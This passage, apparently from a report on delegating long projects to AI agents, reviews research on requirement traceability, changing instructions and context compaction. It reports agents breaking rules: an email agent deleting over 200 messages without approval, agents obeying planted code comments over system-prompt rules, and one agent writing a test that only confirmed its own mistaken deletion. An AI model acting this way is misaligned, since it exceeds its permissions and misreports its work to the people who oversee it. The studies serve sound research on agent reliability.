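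*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a study at a large telecommunications company. The researchers wanted to learn why the company's testing effort did not match the quality of its products, and to do this they needed to connect high-level requirements with test cases. No direct links existed, so they tried to use defect reports and the code changes that fixed the defects, but only about 10 percent of the reports named a code change. They searched four years of messages attached to code changes and found few matches. When they read 50 of the messages, they found that automatic tools had filled in most of them. They had to abandon the study before they could test a solution.

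Yet the company had thousands of developers and kept delivering systems with millions of lines of code to satisfied customers. Fucci and colleagues conclude that researchers may have overstated the need for traceability. They suggest that the company coped through workarounds, its division into teams and the design of its systems. This is a real objection to recording everything, but it is weaker for delegated work, because many of the workarounds depend on people who stay with the company and remember things.

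### R3 without its reason

In the publisher's case, the agent may well see that the client has left, because the cancelled subscriptions are in the billing database it works with every day as it rebuilds the system. But nothing connects those cancellations with the rule on where to store records, so the agent has no reason to reconsider the rule.

Suppose the agent does wonder whether R3 is still necessary. To use invented figures, EU storage costs the publisher €200 a month more than the cheapest alternative, and breaking a contract or a law would cost €100,000. Dropping the rule would save €2,400 over a year, which is worth the risk only if the chance that someone still needs the rule is below 2.4 percent. An agent that knows only the wording of R3 can't be nearly that sure, so it should keep the rule. By the same reasoning, it will keep every other unexplained restriction in the file,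 including those that no longer serve any purpose.

A short note next to R3 would have changed this:

> Required by our largest corporate client's contract. Ask the sales director. Review if the contract ends.

The note names the source and a person to ask, the two things that the practitioners in Gotel and Finkelstein's study valued most. An agent that had the note in its context and came across the cancellation could ask the owner whether anything else required EU storage. The answer might be yes, for example if the sales staff had won a second client on day 8 by promising that all records stay in the EU.

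The note would also help while the rule is in force. For example, the agent might need to send error reports, some containing subscribers' email addresses, to an American monitoring service. Whether those reports count as "customer records" depends on why the rule exists. If a contract requires EU storage, someone should check how the contract defines the term. If the owner only wanted pages to load quickly for European readers, the error reports hardly matter.

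### Chat transcripts as a record of reasons

Transcripts can partly avoid the conflict over who does the recording, because they preserve, without extra work, everything the owner types. If the owner wrote on day 1 that the biggest client insisted on EU storage, the transcript includes the reason. But it leaves out the phone call in which the client made the demand, and anything the owner knows but has never put into words.

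A month of chat is also unstructured, and Gotel and Finkelstein warned that documenting information does not guarantee that anyone can trace it. The important sentence might read "same arrangement as we promised them for the old system", which a search for "EU" or "R3" would miss.

Compaction makes matters worse because a summary can keep the instruction to store records in the EU but drop the remark about the client that explains it, since the agent can keep working without knowing the reason. If the surrounding software saves the full transcript elsewhere, the remark still exists, but the agent won't look for it unless it suspects something is missing.

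Gotel and Finkelstein recommended that human teams write some things down as they work ("eager" recording) and explain others later, when someone asks ("lazy" recording). The later explanation can address the actual question, but it has to come from the people originally responsible, and even they need notes from the time to refresh their memory. An agent asked on day 25 why it chose a particular data centre on day 3 may have nothing about that choice left in its context. It would probably still give a fluent answer, pieced together from the state of the system on day 25.

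Agents make it easier to record reasons as decisions are made. An agent can note why it chose a data centre right away, and it won't resent the extra work or worry about its job. It can record the reason for R3 only if the owner tells it.

### Links recovered by language models

When nobody has recorded the links between requirements and code, software can try to reconstruct them. Language models have revived research on this, partly because coding agents have increased the need for it. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) note that AI-generated code typically lacks explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it. Agents' descriptions of their changes also don't always match what they changed.

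Researchers gave language models a requirement together with a project's entire code and asked which files implemented it. Reading everything in one pass found 80.9 percent of the true links between requirements and files (recall), and 17.8 percent of the suggested links were true (precision), averaged over three projects. A second method, in which one model argued for links, another argued against them and a third decided, had 71.0 percent recall and 24.5 percent precision. An older approach, which first picks out files that resemble the requirement and then judges each one, had 42.3 percent recall and 43.6 percent precision.

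For a project with 100 true links, those averages imply roughly the following:

| Method | True links found | Suggestions to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out similar files, then judge each | 42 | 97 |
| Read all the code in one pass | 81 | 455 |
| Two models argue, a third decides | 71 | 290 |

A person who wants to find most of the links between requirements and files has to reject roughly three to five wrong suggestions for every right one. That is still much less work than checking every pair, since only 1 to 5 percent of pairs are true links in the usual test projects. *R2Code* (2026) tries to make the suggestions more reliable by having the model check its own links for consistency. This can catch contradictions, but not wrong links that are consistent.

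Wording also affects link recovery. In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) tested five recovery methods on 189 descriptions of how people use a system and examined 28 features of the text that engineers usually regard as defects. Some of these features, such as sentences that don't start with a noun phrase, made links harder to recover. But descriptions that included implementation details, which engineers normally advise against, were easier to link, presumably because they share more vocabulary with the code.

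One of the supposed defects was including the justification for a decision in a requirement. Hey and Frattini found that most of the surplus information in their test material clarified what the system does rather than justifying anything. Because the texts contain so few reasons, a good score on them is little evidence that a model can recover reasons.

Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, come closer to covering the period before the specification is written. Working with a Huawei research centre, they had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 link a project's goals to developers' discussions and explain each link. They scored the links numerically and had people assess the explanations. The models' performance on this and the study's other requirements tasks ranged from moderate to high. A model that can make such links could probably find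 the owner's remark about the old system, which a keyword search would miss.

Where the link ends determines whether the result is evidence or a guess. A link from R3 to a database setting describes the present system, and anyone can check it by reading the code. A link from R3 to a message written on day 1 is evidence of the reason because the message is a record from the time, though it may show only that someone mentioned the client, not that the contract was decisive. *ReqToCode* (2026) observes that all recovery methods work retrospectively. If nobody wrote the reason down, these methods cannot recover it, and an explanation from the model is a guess based on why people usually make such rules.

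The obvious guess about why R3 exists is data protection law, which is plausible but wrong in this example. If the agent recorded that guess in the file as the reason, later readers would take it for the owner's own explanation. They would then think the client's departure was irrelevant, and R3 would be even harder to remove than if the file gave no reason.

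## What agents do when the user changes an instruction

After the publisher's owner tells the agent about the switch to annual plans, the agent's context contains both versions of R1 and the agent's own work on monthly billing. The agent should now follow only the new version. Researchers tested this ability in 2025 and 2026, mostly in conversations much shorter than a month of work.

### The switch to annual billing as an edit

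Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure what happens when a model has to follow a user's current wishes after earlier ones have lapsed. They represent what the user wants as a set of goals, G = {g₁, ..., gₙ}, which the user can edit in three ways:

- Add(g) puts a goal into the set: G ∪ {g}.
- Delete(g) takes a goal out: G \ {g}.
- Replace(g, g′) swaps one goal for another: (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

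The edits turn an initial set, G₀, into a final set, G*, and the grader scores the model's answer against G* alone.

In the publisher example, A is annual billing, P is the rule that the giver of a gift subscription pays, and D is a 5 percent discount for early renewal. The owner requests D on day 12 and drops it the next day.

| Day | Edit | Goals in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
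| 10 | Replace(R1, A) | A, R2, R3, R4 |
| 12 | Add(D) | A, R2, R3, R4, D |
| 13 | Delete(D) | A, R2, R3, R4 |
| 25 | Add(P) | A, R2, R3, R4, P |

The client's departure on day 15 is missing because the owner has not told the agent to drop R3.

IntentFlux puts two kinds of outdated information into a conversation. A variant is a plausible value that the user later replaces, like monthly billing. A decoy is a plausible requirement that the user later withdraws, like the discount. Zhang and colleagues keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade. If the grader checks invoice totals, the discount is usable because an agent that still applies it will get the totals wrong. A withdrawn request for a blue logo would not be, because an agent could keep obeying it and still get full marks.

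The notation leaves out two consequences of the switch: its effect on R2, which the table shows as unchanged, and the agent's leftover work, which is not one of the owner's goals.

### Results for eight models

Zhang and colleagues started from existing tasks with graders, including programming, arithmetic, database queries, summaries and calls to software tools. In the clean condition, the model receives G* in a single message. In the drift condition, it has to work out G* from a conversation full of edits that ends with a neutral request for the answer. The gap is the share of fully correct answers in the clean condition minus the share in the drift condition, for the same model, tasks and grader.

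The difficulty levels allow up to one, three or five variants per goal and the same number of decoys, but conversations usually contained fewer. In a calibration run on 627 tasks, conversations at the hard level averaged 2.2 variants and 2.5 decoys over 37 turns, compared with 0.95 variants and 0.6 decoys over 13 turns at the easy level.

The main test used 125 tasks. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers:

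| Model | Clean | Easy drift | Medium drift | Hard drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59 | 34 | 24 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58 | 37 | 38 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 38 | 32 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 58 | 37 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 38 | 26 | 22 |
| HY3 | 59 | 33 | 30 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64 | 45 | 31 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59 | 29 | 24 | 23 |

Every model's score fell by 34 to 45 percentage points from the clean condition to the hard one. The clean scores look low mostly because 42 of the tasks ask for a summary or a description of a table, where full credit requires a perfect score. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got a perfect score on those tasks, even in the clean condition. On the other 83 tasks, it gave 79 correct answers in the clean condition and 33 in the hard one.

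Models often correctly left a deleted goal out of the answer, and some of their errors came from misapplying new instructions rather than following old ones. In the tool-calling tasks, a common mistake after a replacement was to put the new value in the wrong place. For example, the publisher's agent might start sending reminders once a year but keep charging monthly.

### Length, and requirements that arrive in pieces

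To test whether models do worse simply because the conversations are long, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first message, then added neutral confirmations that nothing had changed until the conversation had as many turns as the one with changing requirements. With partial credit counted, the model scored 0.778 on the single message, 0.734 on the padded conversation and 0.469 on the conversation with changes. (The paper doesn't state the difficulty level for the last figure.) Length alone therefore lowered the score by 0.044, and the changes lowered it by a further 0.265. Arithmetic was an exception, with the score falling from 0.952 to 0.667 in the padded conversation and no lower with changes, apparently because the model committed to an answer too early.

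But the padded conversation also differs from the drift version by stating all the requirements at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when requirements arrive in pieces. It split a complete instruction into "shards". The first shard gives the general request, and each later one adds a detail without withdrawing anything. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of these tasks and found that spreading them over several turns lowered the average accuracy of eight models from 91.7 to 55.4 percent.

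Part of the IntentFlux gap therefore probably comes from having to assemble scattered requirements, whether or not any of them are out of date. The difference between the easy and hard levels may better show how much outdated information hurts performance, since both levels have the same tasks and final goals. This difference ranges from 6 to 26 points across the eight models, though the hard conversations are also longer.

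Coding agents can benefit from receiving requirements in stages. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 programming tasks, either with the full specification at the start or as a series of requests that only added or clarified requirements. The success rate was 40.3 percent with the full specification and 51.6 percent with staged requests. For GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested, it rose from 59.0 to 68.9 percent. This may be because an agent that builds and tests one addition at a time has working code to rely on and doesn't have to reconstruct everything from the conversation.

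### Rejected ideas, revisions and new tasks

Chen and colleagues also isolated the effect of a single change. In one of their examples, a chef buys four bags of onions and the model has to calculate the cost. The user then asks two clarifying questions, or suggests two bags and accepts the change, or suggests two bags and rejects it. Average accuracy over the eight models was as follows:

| After the requirement comes up, the user | Accuracy |
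|---|---|
| continues with the task | 55.4% |
| asks two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

Accepted changes reduced accuracy only slightly more than two harmless questions did. Rejected changes reduced it more, even though they left the task the same. Chen and colleagues examined the new errors, meaning answers that were right without the proposal and wrong with it. The rejected value appeared in 60 percent of new errors after a rejection, and the replaced value appeared in 31 percent of those after an acceptance. In one case, a user rejected a change from $0.80 to $0.90 a task, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 to calculate a worker's earnings.

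Accuracy also fell as rejected proposals accumulated. After four rejected proposals about the same requirement, the average accuracy of four models was 21 points lower than with no proposals, compared with 8 points lower after four rounds of clarification. An owner who suggests weekly billing, then quarterly billing, then drops both may confuse an agent more than an owner who decides to switch to annual plans.

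Among the recent models in this study, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 253 of the 414 tasks when no change was proposed, 257 after a change was accepted and 241 after one was rejected. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 261, 247 and 223. A single clear replacement therefore did not measurably reduce the number of tasks Sonnet 5 solved, but both models did far worse than when they received the task in a single message.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, compared the effects of a user revealing a detail, revising one, and switching to a related task that shares some of the earlier details. They started with an existing problem and invented earlier requests leading up to it, so that the original grader could still score the final answer. On arithmetic, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0 percent with a single message, 97.0 after two revisions and 87.5 after two switches. With two changes of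 each kind, it scored 80.5.

The publisher's change from monthly to annual plans is a revision, while asking the agent to stop building the billing system and write a report on lapsed subscribers would be a switch. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, and it was right 96 percent of the time after two revisions and 82 percent after two switches.

Some low scores in the study have causes other than misunderstanding. On software tasks, GPT 5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero when users revealed, revised and switched their instructions, but it had often reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn. It spent nearly all of its calls looking through files and fewer than four in 100 running or changing code. GPT 5.5 fell only from 86 to 80 percent on the same tasks.

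In *SpecPath* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues found no average loss in success rate. For each of five programming tasks, they wrote several request histories that led to the same final requirements. Agents succeeded 78.8 percent of the time when they received the requirements directly, 81.1 percent when a later message replaced an earlier rule, and 80.3 percent when the user cancelled a temporary one. But in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct request, it failed with at least one of the four other histories.

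That last figure is probably less bad than it sounds. In 19 of those cases, the agent failed when the user had only repeated the request. Agents also vary from run to run. If each run had a 10 percent chance of failing for unrelated reasons, about 34 percent of sets of four would include a failure. More important for the publisher, these agents read the whole history before they wrote any code. They had to decide which requirement was current, but they had no half-built monthly billing system to undo.

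### How realistic the conversations are

Users in these experiments are scripts or language models. For IntentFlux, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the user's messages, and 96 percent of a sample of 100 expressed the planned edit faithfully. The edits still followed a schedule, whereas the publisher's owner decided who pays for gifts after seeing an invoice. *TurnFlow* (2026) argues that simulated users should react to the model's intermediate replies. A real owner might notice a monthly charge on a sample invoice and correct the agent, so the scripted results may be too pessimistic. They could also be too optimistic, because real owners often announce changes vaguely ("do it the way we discussed with sales"), and the benchmarks mostly use clear instructions.

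*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user adds, removes and modifies constraints, changes the subject and returns to old topics. The user gives up after three failures in a row, so the length of a conversation depends on the model. GPT-5 lasted an average of 19 turns and got 14 of them entirely right. Its longest run without a mistake averaged about nine turns. These scores combine failures caused by outdated constraints with all other failures to follow instructions.

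Even 37 turns is short compared with a month of delegated work. The models tested in IntentFlux are also no longer the strongest, and there seem to be no published IntentFlux results for newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Results for newer models in the other studies suggest that simple revisions now cause only small losses in some kinds of task, but those studies don't test dozens of edits spread over weeks.

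### Summaries and rebuilt requirements

An agent that works for weeks has to shorten its history, and a good summary might remove old instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested two programs that manage an agent's history, using Qwen3.5-122B on the medium-difficulty conversations. The model scored 0.367 without either program, 0.354 with Deep Agents, which keeps a running summary, and 0.392 with OpenHarness, which compacts the history in two phases.

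An accurate summary can still fail to show which instruction is current. For example, "The owner asked for monthly billing and later discussed annual plans" preserves both values but leaves the model to decide which one applies. This can happen because the summarizer's job is to choose what information to keep, which may include instructions that are no longer in force.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, StateForge, makes that decision explicitly. After each user message, a tracker, which is a language model, updates a list of the current requirements. The list separates the user's stated requirements from conclusions the model has drawn from them. If the user deletes or replaces a requirement, the tracker removes it along with the conclusions that depended on it. The software then inserts the list just before the user's latest message. A final check can make the model try again if the answer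 has the wrong format.

StateForge raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467, again for Qwen3.5-122B at medium difficulty. Giving the model the true final requirements instead of the tracker's estimate raised it to 0.549, still below the 0.778 for a single message. So StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss, and the true requirements recovered less than half. In both cases, the old conversation remained in the context. Tack and colleagues also found a partial recovery when they restated the user's current intent to GPT 5.5 at every turn of a database task. After two switches, this raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single message.

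It is unclear whether StateForge's gain comes from its structured list. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428, while a plain recap that used as many model calls and as much text scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports different drift scores for the same model: 0.469 in the test of length, 0.367 here and 0.240 in the main results at medium difficulty. It doesn't explain why they differ, so scores can only be safely compared within one experiment.

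The quality of the list matters a great deal, however. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, but one with 2 billion lowered the score to 0.156, far below the 0.367 from the earlier run without a tracker. This suggests that a bad list is worse than none. After further training, a 2-billion-parameter tracker did nearly as well as the largest one.

The user can also list the current requirements. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 tasks in which Qwen3.5-122B used tools in simulated services such as food delivery. It scored 0.697 when given the final requirements directly, 0.594 when the requirements changed during the conversation, and 0.720 when the user restated them all at the end. It completed 19 percent of tasks perfectly in all three cases, so restating helped only with partial credit. Restating is still an easy precaution for a user who has changed several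 instructions in a week.

### Work that rests on the old instruction

Updating an agent's list of requirements doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents partway through 165 tasks on simulated websites, where a click or a completed form has lasting effects. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user specified Randyland as the starting point. One agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. Another succeeded by changing the field and having the site recalculate the route.

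Overall, agents in this study did better with more interruptions. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 5 percent of tasks with no interruption and 42 percent with three. But the researchers removed necessary information from the first request and supplied it in the interruptions, so the improvement doesn't show that changing instructions is harmless.

For the publisher, the equivalent of the "From" field is ten days of design decisions. Some depend on monthly billing and some don't:

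| The agent's decision | Rests on | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Tables hold twelve charges a year | R1 | redo |
| Retry a failed card before next month's charge | R1 | redo |
| Refunds need no special handling | R1 | reconsider |
| Use an EU data centre | R3 | keep |
| Let the payment company store card details | R1 and security | check |

The last row is a problem for any rule that requires removing everything built on a withdrawn instruction. Monthly charging was one reason to store cards with the payment company, but keeping card numbers off the publisher's own servers is another, and that reason still holds. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) warns that deleting every conclusion derived from a faulty premise also deletes conclusions that have other support. It proposes checking whether the remaining reasons are enough to support each conclusion.

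Since the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, some programs have recorded the justification for each belief and withdrawn the belief when its justification fails. A language model is not given these justifications, so it has to infer what depends on what. Two pieces of information can share a topic without one depending on the other. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a later conversation about train travel leaves an existing itinerary valid, while a new destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old one. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), which describes a memory system of this kind, acknowledges that wrong judgements about dependencies lead to missed or unnecessary revisions. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) observes that tests of agents' memory mostly check whether a record is right when the agent writes or recalls it, not whether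 it is still safe to act on.

The clearest measurements of leftover work concern code. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took 34 popular Python projects and put back old code that their developers had since deleted, alongside the current code. In each of the 200 tasks, the old code made some of the project's tests fail. It averaged 257 lines across 16 files, and the agent had to find and remove it without damaging anything else.

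GPT-6 Astra did best, but fully succeeded in only 23 percent of tasks. It removed 76 percent of the obsolete lines on average, so it usually found most of the old code but missed some or broke something that was still needed. When the researchers gave three other models a smaller set of tasks without explicitly asking for a cleanup, the share of obsolete lines the models removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points.

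The publisher's agent would have an easier job in one respect, since it wrote the monthly billing code itself and may have notes on it. Yuan and colleagues' agents worked on other people's code and could not see the project's history. But the second result suggests that an owner who only changes R1 to "annually" should not expect the old code to disappear. It is probably safer to ask the agent, as a separate job, to look for everything that assumed monthly billing.

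The agent's own tests may not reveal whether it did that job properly. In one RepoClean task, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the current program still needed, then ran a test that checked only that the function was gone. The test passed, but one of the project's existing tests now failed. Likewise, finding no remaining mention of "monthly" in the publisher's code would not show that the system can refund someone who cancels an annual plan in March.

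## How agents lose instructions that have not changed

When a compaction drops R4, the rule against emailing customers before the owner approves the launch, the agent carries on as if the rule had never existed. The publisher's owner has not changed the rule, so the agent receives no message like the one it got about the switch to annual plans.

### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had a similar experience with OpenClaw, an open-source agent she used to sort her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails once she connected it to her main inbox. Yue disclosed the incident herself in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. Krebs on Security (2026) describes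 screenshots of her ordering the agent to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened while the large inbox was being compacted. One incident can't show that compaction caused the deletions, so *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation 100 times. The researchers gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), their software compacted it and sent the model a message such as "continue".

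The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary omitted the approval rule in 75 sessions, and the agent broke the rule in 28 of those (37 percent). When the summary kept the rule, the agent broke it in 2 of 25 sessions (8 percent).

Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. A reminder restores the rule but doesn't correct the changed task, which may explain some of the remaining deletions.

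### What each compaction costs

Small risks compound over compactions as they do over an agent's steps. If R4 has an independent 98 percent chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving 20 of them is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

which leaves a one-in-three chance that it disappears during the project. The full conversation often still exists in storage. But as *Context Compaction Theory* explains, the agent doesn't work from it, because it would then have to compact the whole history again for every query.

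*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* measured such losses in agents rebuilding existing programs from scratch. The first message set three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The instructions for writing summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary still omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

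About 69 percent of the rules survived the first compaction, and about 36 percent survived ten. If each compaction lost the same share of the remaining rules, as the simple formula assumes, less than 3 percent would have survived ten. One possible reason for the difference is that a summary with a clear list of rules is easy for the next summarizer to copy. Another is that the averages combine very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so most of the rules that lasted were probably in Opus's summaries. In either case, it would help the publisher's owner to read the first summary.

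The 98 percent in the illustration is probably too high for a rule like R4, since prohibitions are among the instructions that compaction drops most often. In the 44 real coding sessions the same researchers examined, the next summary lost 19 percent of users' constraints overall and 37 percent of those about what not to do or touch.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. The summarizers they tested kept, on average, only 17 percent of the constraints inserted into long conversations. Most of these summarizers were fairly small open-weight models, and many of the conversations were stitched together from separate ones, so the constraints had little to do with the text around them. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98 percent in one setting and fewer than 7 percent in another.

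Users can slightly improve the odds that a rule survives summarization. Rules stated near the end of the conversation usually survived more often, and in one test, introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised its survival rate from 9 to 22 percent. Keeping the rules separate from the summary worked far better. A small model that only collected the user's constraints as they arrived captured more than 90 percent of them, so recognizing a rule is evidently not the main difficulty.

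### From a missing rule to a broken one

An agent can lose a rule without ever breaking it, if nothing in the work calls for the forbidden action, and it can break a rule that it still has. In the program-rebuilding tests, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the link more directly. Each of its nine tasks states a rule, such as not sending email outside the company, fills the context with other work, and then makes a request that would break the rule. Seven models never broke a rule while the full conversation was in context. After one compaction, they broke one in 30 percent of runs. For 81 of the compacted runs, three language models judged whether the rule had survived compaction. They judged that it had in 18 runs, and the agent obeyed it in all of them. In the other 63,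 the agent broke the rule 40 percent of the time, close to the 37 percent in the inbox experiment.

The 30 percent figure can't be used to predict ordinary use, because every task ended with a request to break a rule and the summaries were very short. When Chen raised the summary length limit from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules that survived rose from 23 to 88 percent.

Chen also found that compaction raised violations of company-specific policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, by only 6. Models tend to respect those norms without a reminder. R4 is more like a company-specific policy. Businesses normally announce new billing systems to subscribers, so R4 is the agent's only instruction to wait.

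The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 33 points when it was in the output of a tool. The publisher's agent read R4 from a file on day 1, so the rule entered its context as tool output. If the software had loaded the file into the system message instead, the compaction on day 20 would have left R4 in place.

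### Handoffs between agents

When a lead agent passes part of a job to another agent, it has to restate the task, and the second agent starts with only what the brief contains. This carries much the same risk as compaction. Few studies seem to have measured directly how often handoffs lose rules, but Chen tested a similar case in which one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is large. An agent's good record on its own summaries may therefore be a poor guide to how well it follows rules when another model writes the brief.

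Handing work to several agents at once also creates more chances to lose an instruction. If the publisher's lead agent briefs 20 others, and each brief has an independent 98 percent chance of including R4, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one omits it. Twenty compactions in a row carry the same risk, but here it all arises on the day the briefs go out. Including R4 in the other 19 briefs doesn't help if the agent without it can email all 40,000 subscribers.

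### Recent work as a pattern to copy

An instruction can lose influence while it is still in the context. One possible reason is that models give more weight to recent text than to an instruction far back in the conversation. In an early test, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. In one set of runs, the lasting goal was to minimize carbon emissions, but the agent first had to maximize profits for up to 64 simulated quarters. They then measured whether it returned to the original goal. An agent that normally put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks but only 60 percent afterward had a drift score of 0.2.

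Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying suitable stocks in all 240 of these runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling shares left over from the profit-seeking period than at buying the right new ones, much as coding agents have trouble removing obsolete code.

To test whether distance caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length, and the models drifted much less. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to be copying what they had apparently done before. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

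If they are right, 20 days without emailing a customer should make the publisher's agent more likely to respect R4. But if the agent has sent test reminders to the publisher's staff every day, its context will be full of examples of writing and sending messages without asking anyone. Replacing the staff addresses with subscribers' addresses would be a small change to that routine.

Some changes in behavior do not build up gradually. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines the tone of models' answers in 57 real work sessions, most of them programming. A model that disclaims any preferences in a fresh chat might name a favorite programming language during a session. Such changes often appeared by the first point measured, and compaction neither reliably reversed them nor made them worse. Tone differs from rule-following, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent's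 behavior always worsens steadily as a session gets longer.

### Rules that conflict with a favored value

Training gives models preferences of their own, such as a preference for security over convenience. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested what happens when an instruction conflicts with such a preference. They gave three coding agents a series of 12 programming requests and a rule in the system prompt, and repeated each experiment ten times. One rule required the agent to reuse a cached login check to save time. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule, written at first as friendly tips from colleagues and later as warnings from auditors.

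With these comments present, GPT-5 mini broke the time-saving rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it broke it in every run. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which required a fresh security check, when the comments argued for speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom broke any rule without pressure, but it broke some when the comments appealed to privacy or security. In one experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse and abandoned a privacy rule in favor of more useful data.

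The rule was in the system prompt throughout, so these agents had not forgotten it. Some of the comments also looked like official notices, and an agent that obeyed one may have mistaken it for a newer instruction. A careful employee who found a notice like that would probably stop and ask. The codebases were small, and the researchers designed the rules to force a choice between two values, so the violation rates are weak evidence of how often agents would break rules in ordinary projects.

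For the publisher, the pressure might come from a comment in the old billing code that reads "customers must hear about billing changes 30 days in advance". A model may well favor telling customers about charges, so the agent could email them even with R4 still in its context, and repeating R4 might not help.

### Damage to the files themselves

Rereading the specification restores a lost instruction only if the file is still correct. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how well documents survive repeated editing by language models. It paired each edit with a second edit that reverses it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merges them, which would reproduce the original ledger if the model made no errors. The paper tested 19 models on 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, with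 ten such pairs of edits in a row.

The three best models lost about 25 percent of the content on average. Their scores, where 100 means that the document came back intact, were as follows:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Each edit took place in a new session, so compaction did not contribute to the losses. Early scores did not reliably predict final ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, but ended at 48 and 64. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code did not improve their scores. Python code was the main exception to the decline, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

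Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* clarified the paper after it attracted attention. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of how well content survives, not a measure of whether users get what they need. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking the work as it proceeds.

A four-line file should be much easier to preserve than a ledger, so these scores don't predict what would happen to R4. R4 is at risk if the agent maintains the file itself. While rewriting R1 for annual plans, the agent might also shorten R4 to "email customers at launch", which leaves out the owner's approval. It would then pick up the wrong rule every time it reread the file.

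### How often agents depart from instructions

Meta's Wink study gives the best indication of what happens in daily use. Nanda and colleagues used language models to classify about 42,900 sessions that the company's programmers had with coding agents, sampled over five weeks. The agent failed to follow instructions in 15.95 percent of sessions and made unrequested changes in 6.62 percent. These figures include any departure from the request, even one in the agent's first reply, so they don't show how often agents gradually lose an instruction.

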